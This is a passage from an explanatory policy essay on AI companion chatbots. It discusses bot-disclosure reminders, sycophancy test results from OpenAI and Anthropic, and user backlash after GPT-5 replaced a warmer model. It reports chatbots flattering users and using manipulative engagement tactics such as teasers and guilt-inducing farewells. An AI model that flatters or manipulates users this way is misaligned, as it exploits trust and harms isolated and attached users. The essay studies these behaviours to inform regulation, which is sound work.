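Many American bills instead require companies to remind users that they are not talking to a person. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Karpas that almost all users already know this, and that knowing it "doesn't change how our brain works in response."

Several kinds of evidence support Luria. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, 2026) found that teenagers who knew their companion was artificial could still feel guilt, obligation and grief. MSUToday (2026) cites several studies in which people attached to chatbots already knew the chatbots were not human, and reports no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* describes an experiment by Sandra Matz in which personalized messages were just as persuasive when people knew that AI had written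 them. The experiment tested persuasion, so it is only indirect evidence about attachment.

Reminders might even do harm. An opinion paper from February 2026 argues that they could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) raises a similar concern about users who are receiving meaningful support. Both argue from related research, and neither reports a trial in which reminders hurt anyone. The UW-Milwaukee researcher behind the opinion paper and her co-author accept that well-timed reminders may be useful in some contexts. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations.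 Users are most likely to be upset during those conversations, so the timing is hard to get right.

De Freitas, interviewed for the same program as Luria, spoke instead about tactics that users don't notice, such as the teaser, and said regulators may want to define which are acceptable. Telling users that the chatbot is a machine would not expose the teaser, but telling them about the firm's aims might be more useful. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies disclose whether they have optimized each mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. Nobody seems to have tested such a notice, but a study of farewells from an imaginary app gives some reason to expect that users would react to it, since people who found a reply more manipulative were also more inclined to leave the app.

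### What companies have adopted

In its account of withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when it could not measure those problems precisely. In August 2025 it introduced reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, and said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. When it released GPT-5 the same month, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in its own tests.

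In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that outsiders can use to test models for sycophancy and other behavior. Anthropic and OpenAI had also tested each other's models that summer, and Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model tested from either company except OpenAI's o3. A competitor has less reason than a model's developer to be lenient, though both companies stood to benefit if the exercise looked responsible.

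Independent results do not clearly confirm that chatbots have become less deferential. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, found no significant trend since 2024. Their test and OpenAI's measure different things, so both results could be correct. An outside laboratory would have to run OpenAI's test on the same model versions to check the improvement OpenAI reported.

The new measure of success is harder to verify. Two months after OpenAI played down time spent, an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users. The two statements are compatible, since a product can attract more people without keeping each of them longer, but the goal still gave staff a reason to favor whatever brings users back. A company can easily count the break reminders it shows, but whether users stop chatting is a better measure of whether the reminders work.

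Users also resisted the change. Boles describes a study in which De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 54,861 posts from before and after major updates in Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika. In the month after GPT-5 replaced a warmer model, the share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33%. After Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play in 2023, the share in its forum rose from 13% to 38%. OpenAI brought the old model back after users protested, according to Briefly's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*.

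People who post in such forums are more devoted than most users, and GPT-5 differed from its predecessor in more than flattery. Still, the episode shows that reducing deference can lose a company goodwill and hurt people who have become attached. About 15% of the ChatGPT posts expressing this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope." *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends preserving users' shared history with a companion when a firm upgrades it, which might make such changes easier to bear. It also recommends companions that are not needy and that support users' relationships with other people.

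### The case for leaving the choice to adults

Adults may prefer a flattering companion, just as they may prefer undemanding novels or indulgent friends. De Freitas himself told Boles that "attachment to an AI is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. The workshop behind the *AI Companions* report included staff of OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. Participants disagreed about how much intimacy a companion should encourage and when protecting adults becomes paternalistic.

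Anderson and colleagues reply that their mode would be optional and reversible, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Another reply is that people who choose a flattering companion have not agreed to everything its maker does with their trust, such as using their loneliness to sell them a more expensive plan. Rules against that kind of selling would still let people choose flattery. That choice may also be less free than it looks, since some people who rely on chatbots for support say they would rather talk to a person but have no one available.

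A more technical objection is that there is no agreed threshold for excessive deference or attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction, and that people's involvement falls along a wide spectrum. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) warns against "moral panic" and favors parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

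Regulators can partly avoid having to set an acceptable level of deference by comparing a chatbot's answers with one another. If a chatbot tells both sides of a quarrel that they are right, at least one answer is wrong. If it recommends a worse refund to anxious customers than to calm ones, a regulator can object without deciding how warm the chatbot should be. Comparisons work less well for tone, because a considerate person also speaks more gently to someone in distress. They would also miss a chatbot that flattered everyone equally.

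Competition may be the hardest obstacle for a company that tries to stop flattering users on its own. Suppose two candid companion apps have 50 customers each. If one starts flattering and attracts ten customers from the other, the second has good reason to copy it. Once both flatter, each may be back to 50 customers. A rule that applied to both would let them stay candid without losing customers to a rival that flatters, which is an argument for regulation that the companies themselves might accept.

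The rule would not apply to foreign apps or to models that people run on their own computers, so some users would leave for products with fewer safeguards. How many would leave depends on how much users want flattery. Almost half of the people who compared unlabeled chatbots preferred a neutral or challenging one, so a candid chatbot would still have customers. The users most attached to flattery would probably leave first, and they may be the people the rule was meant to protect.
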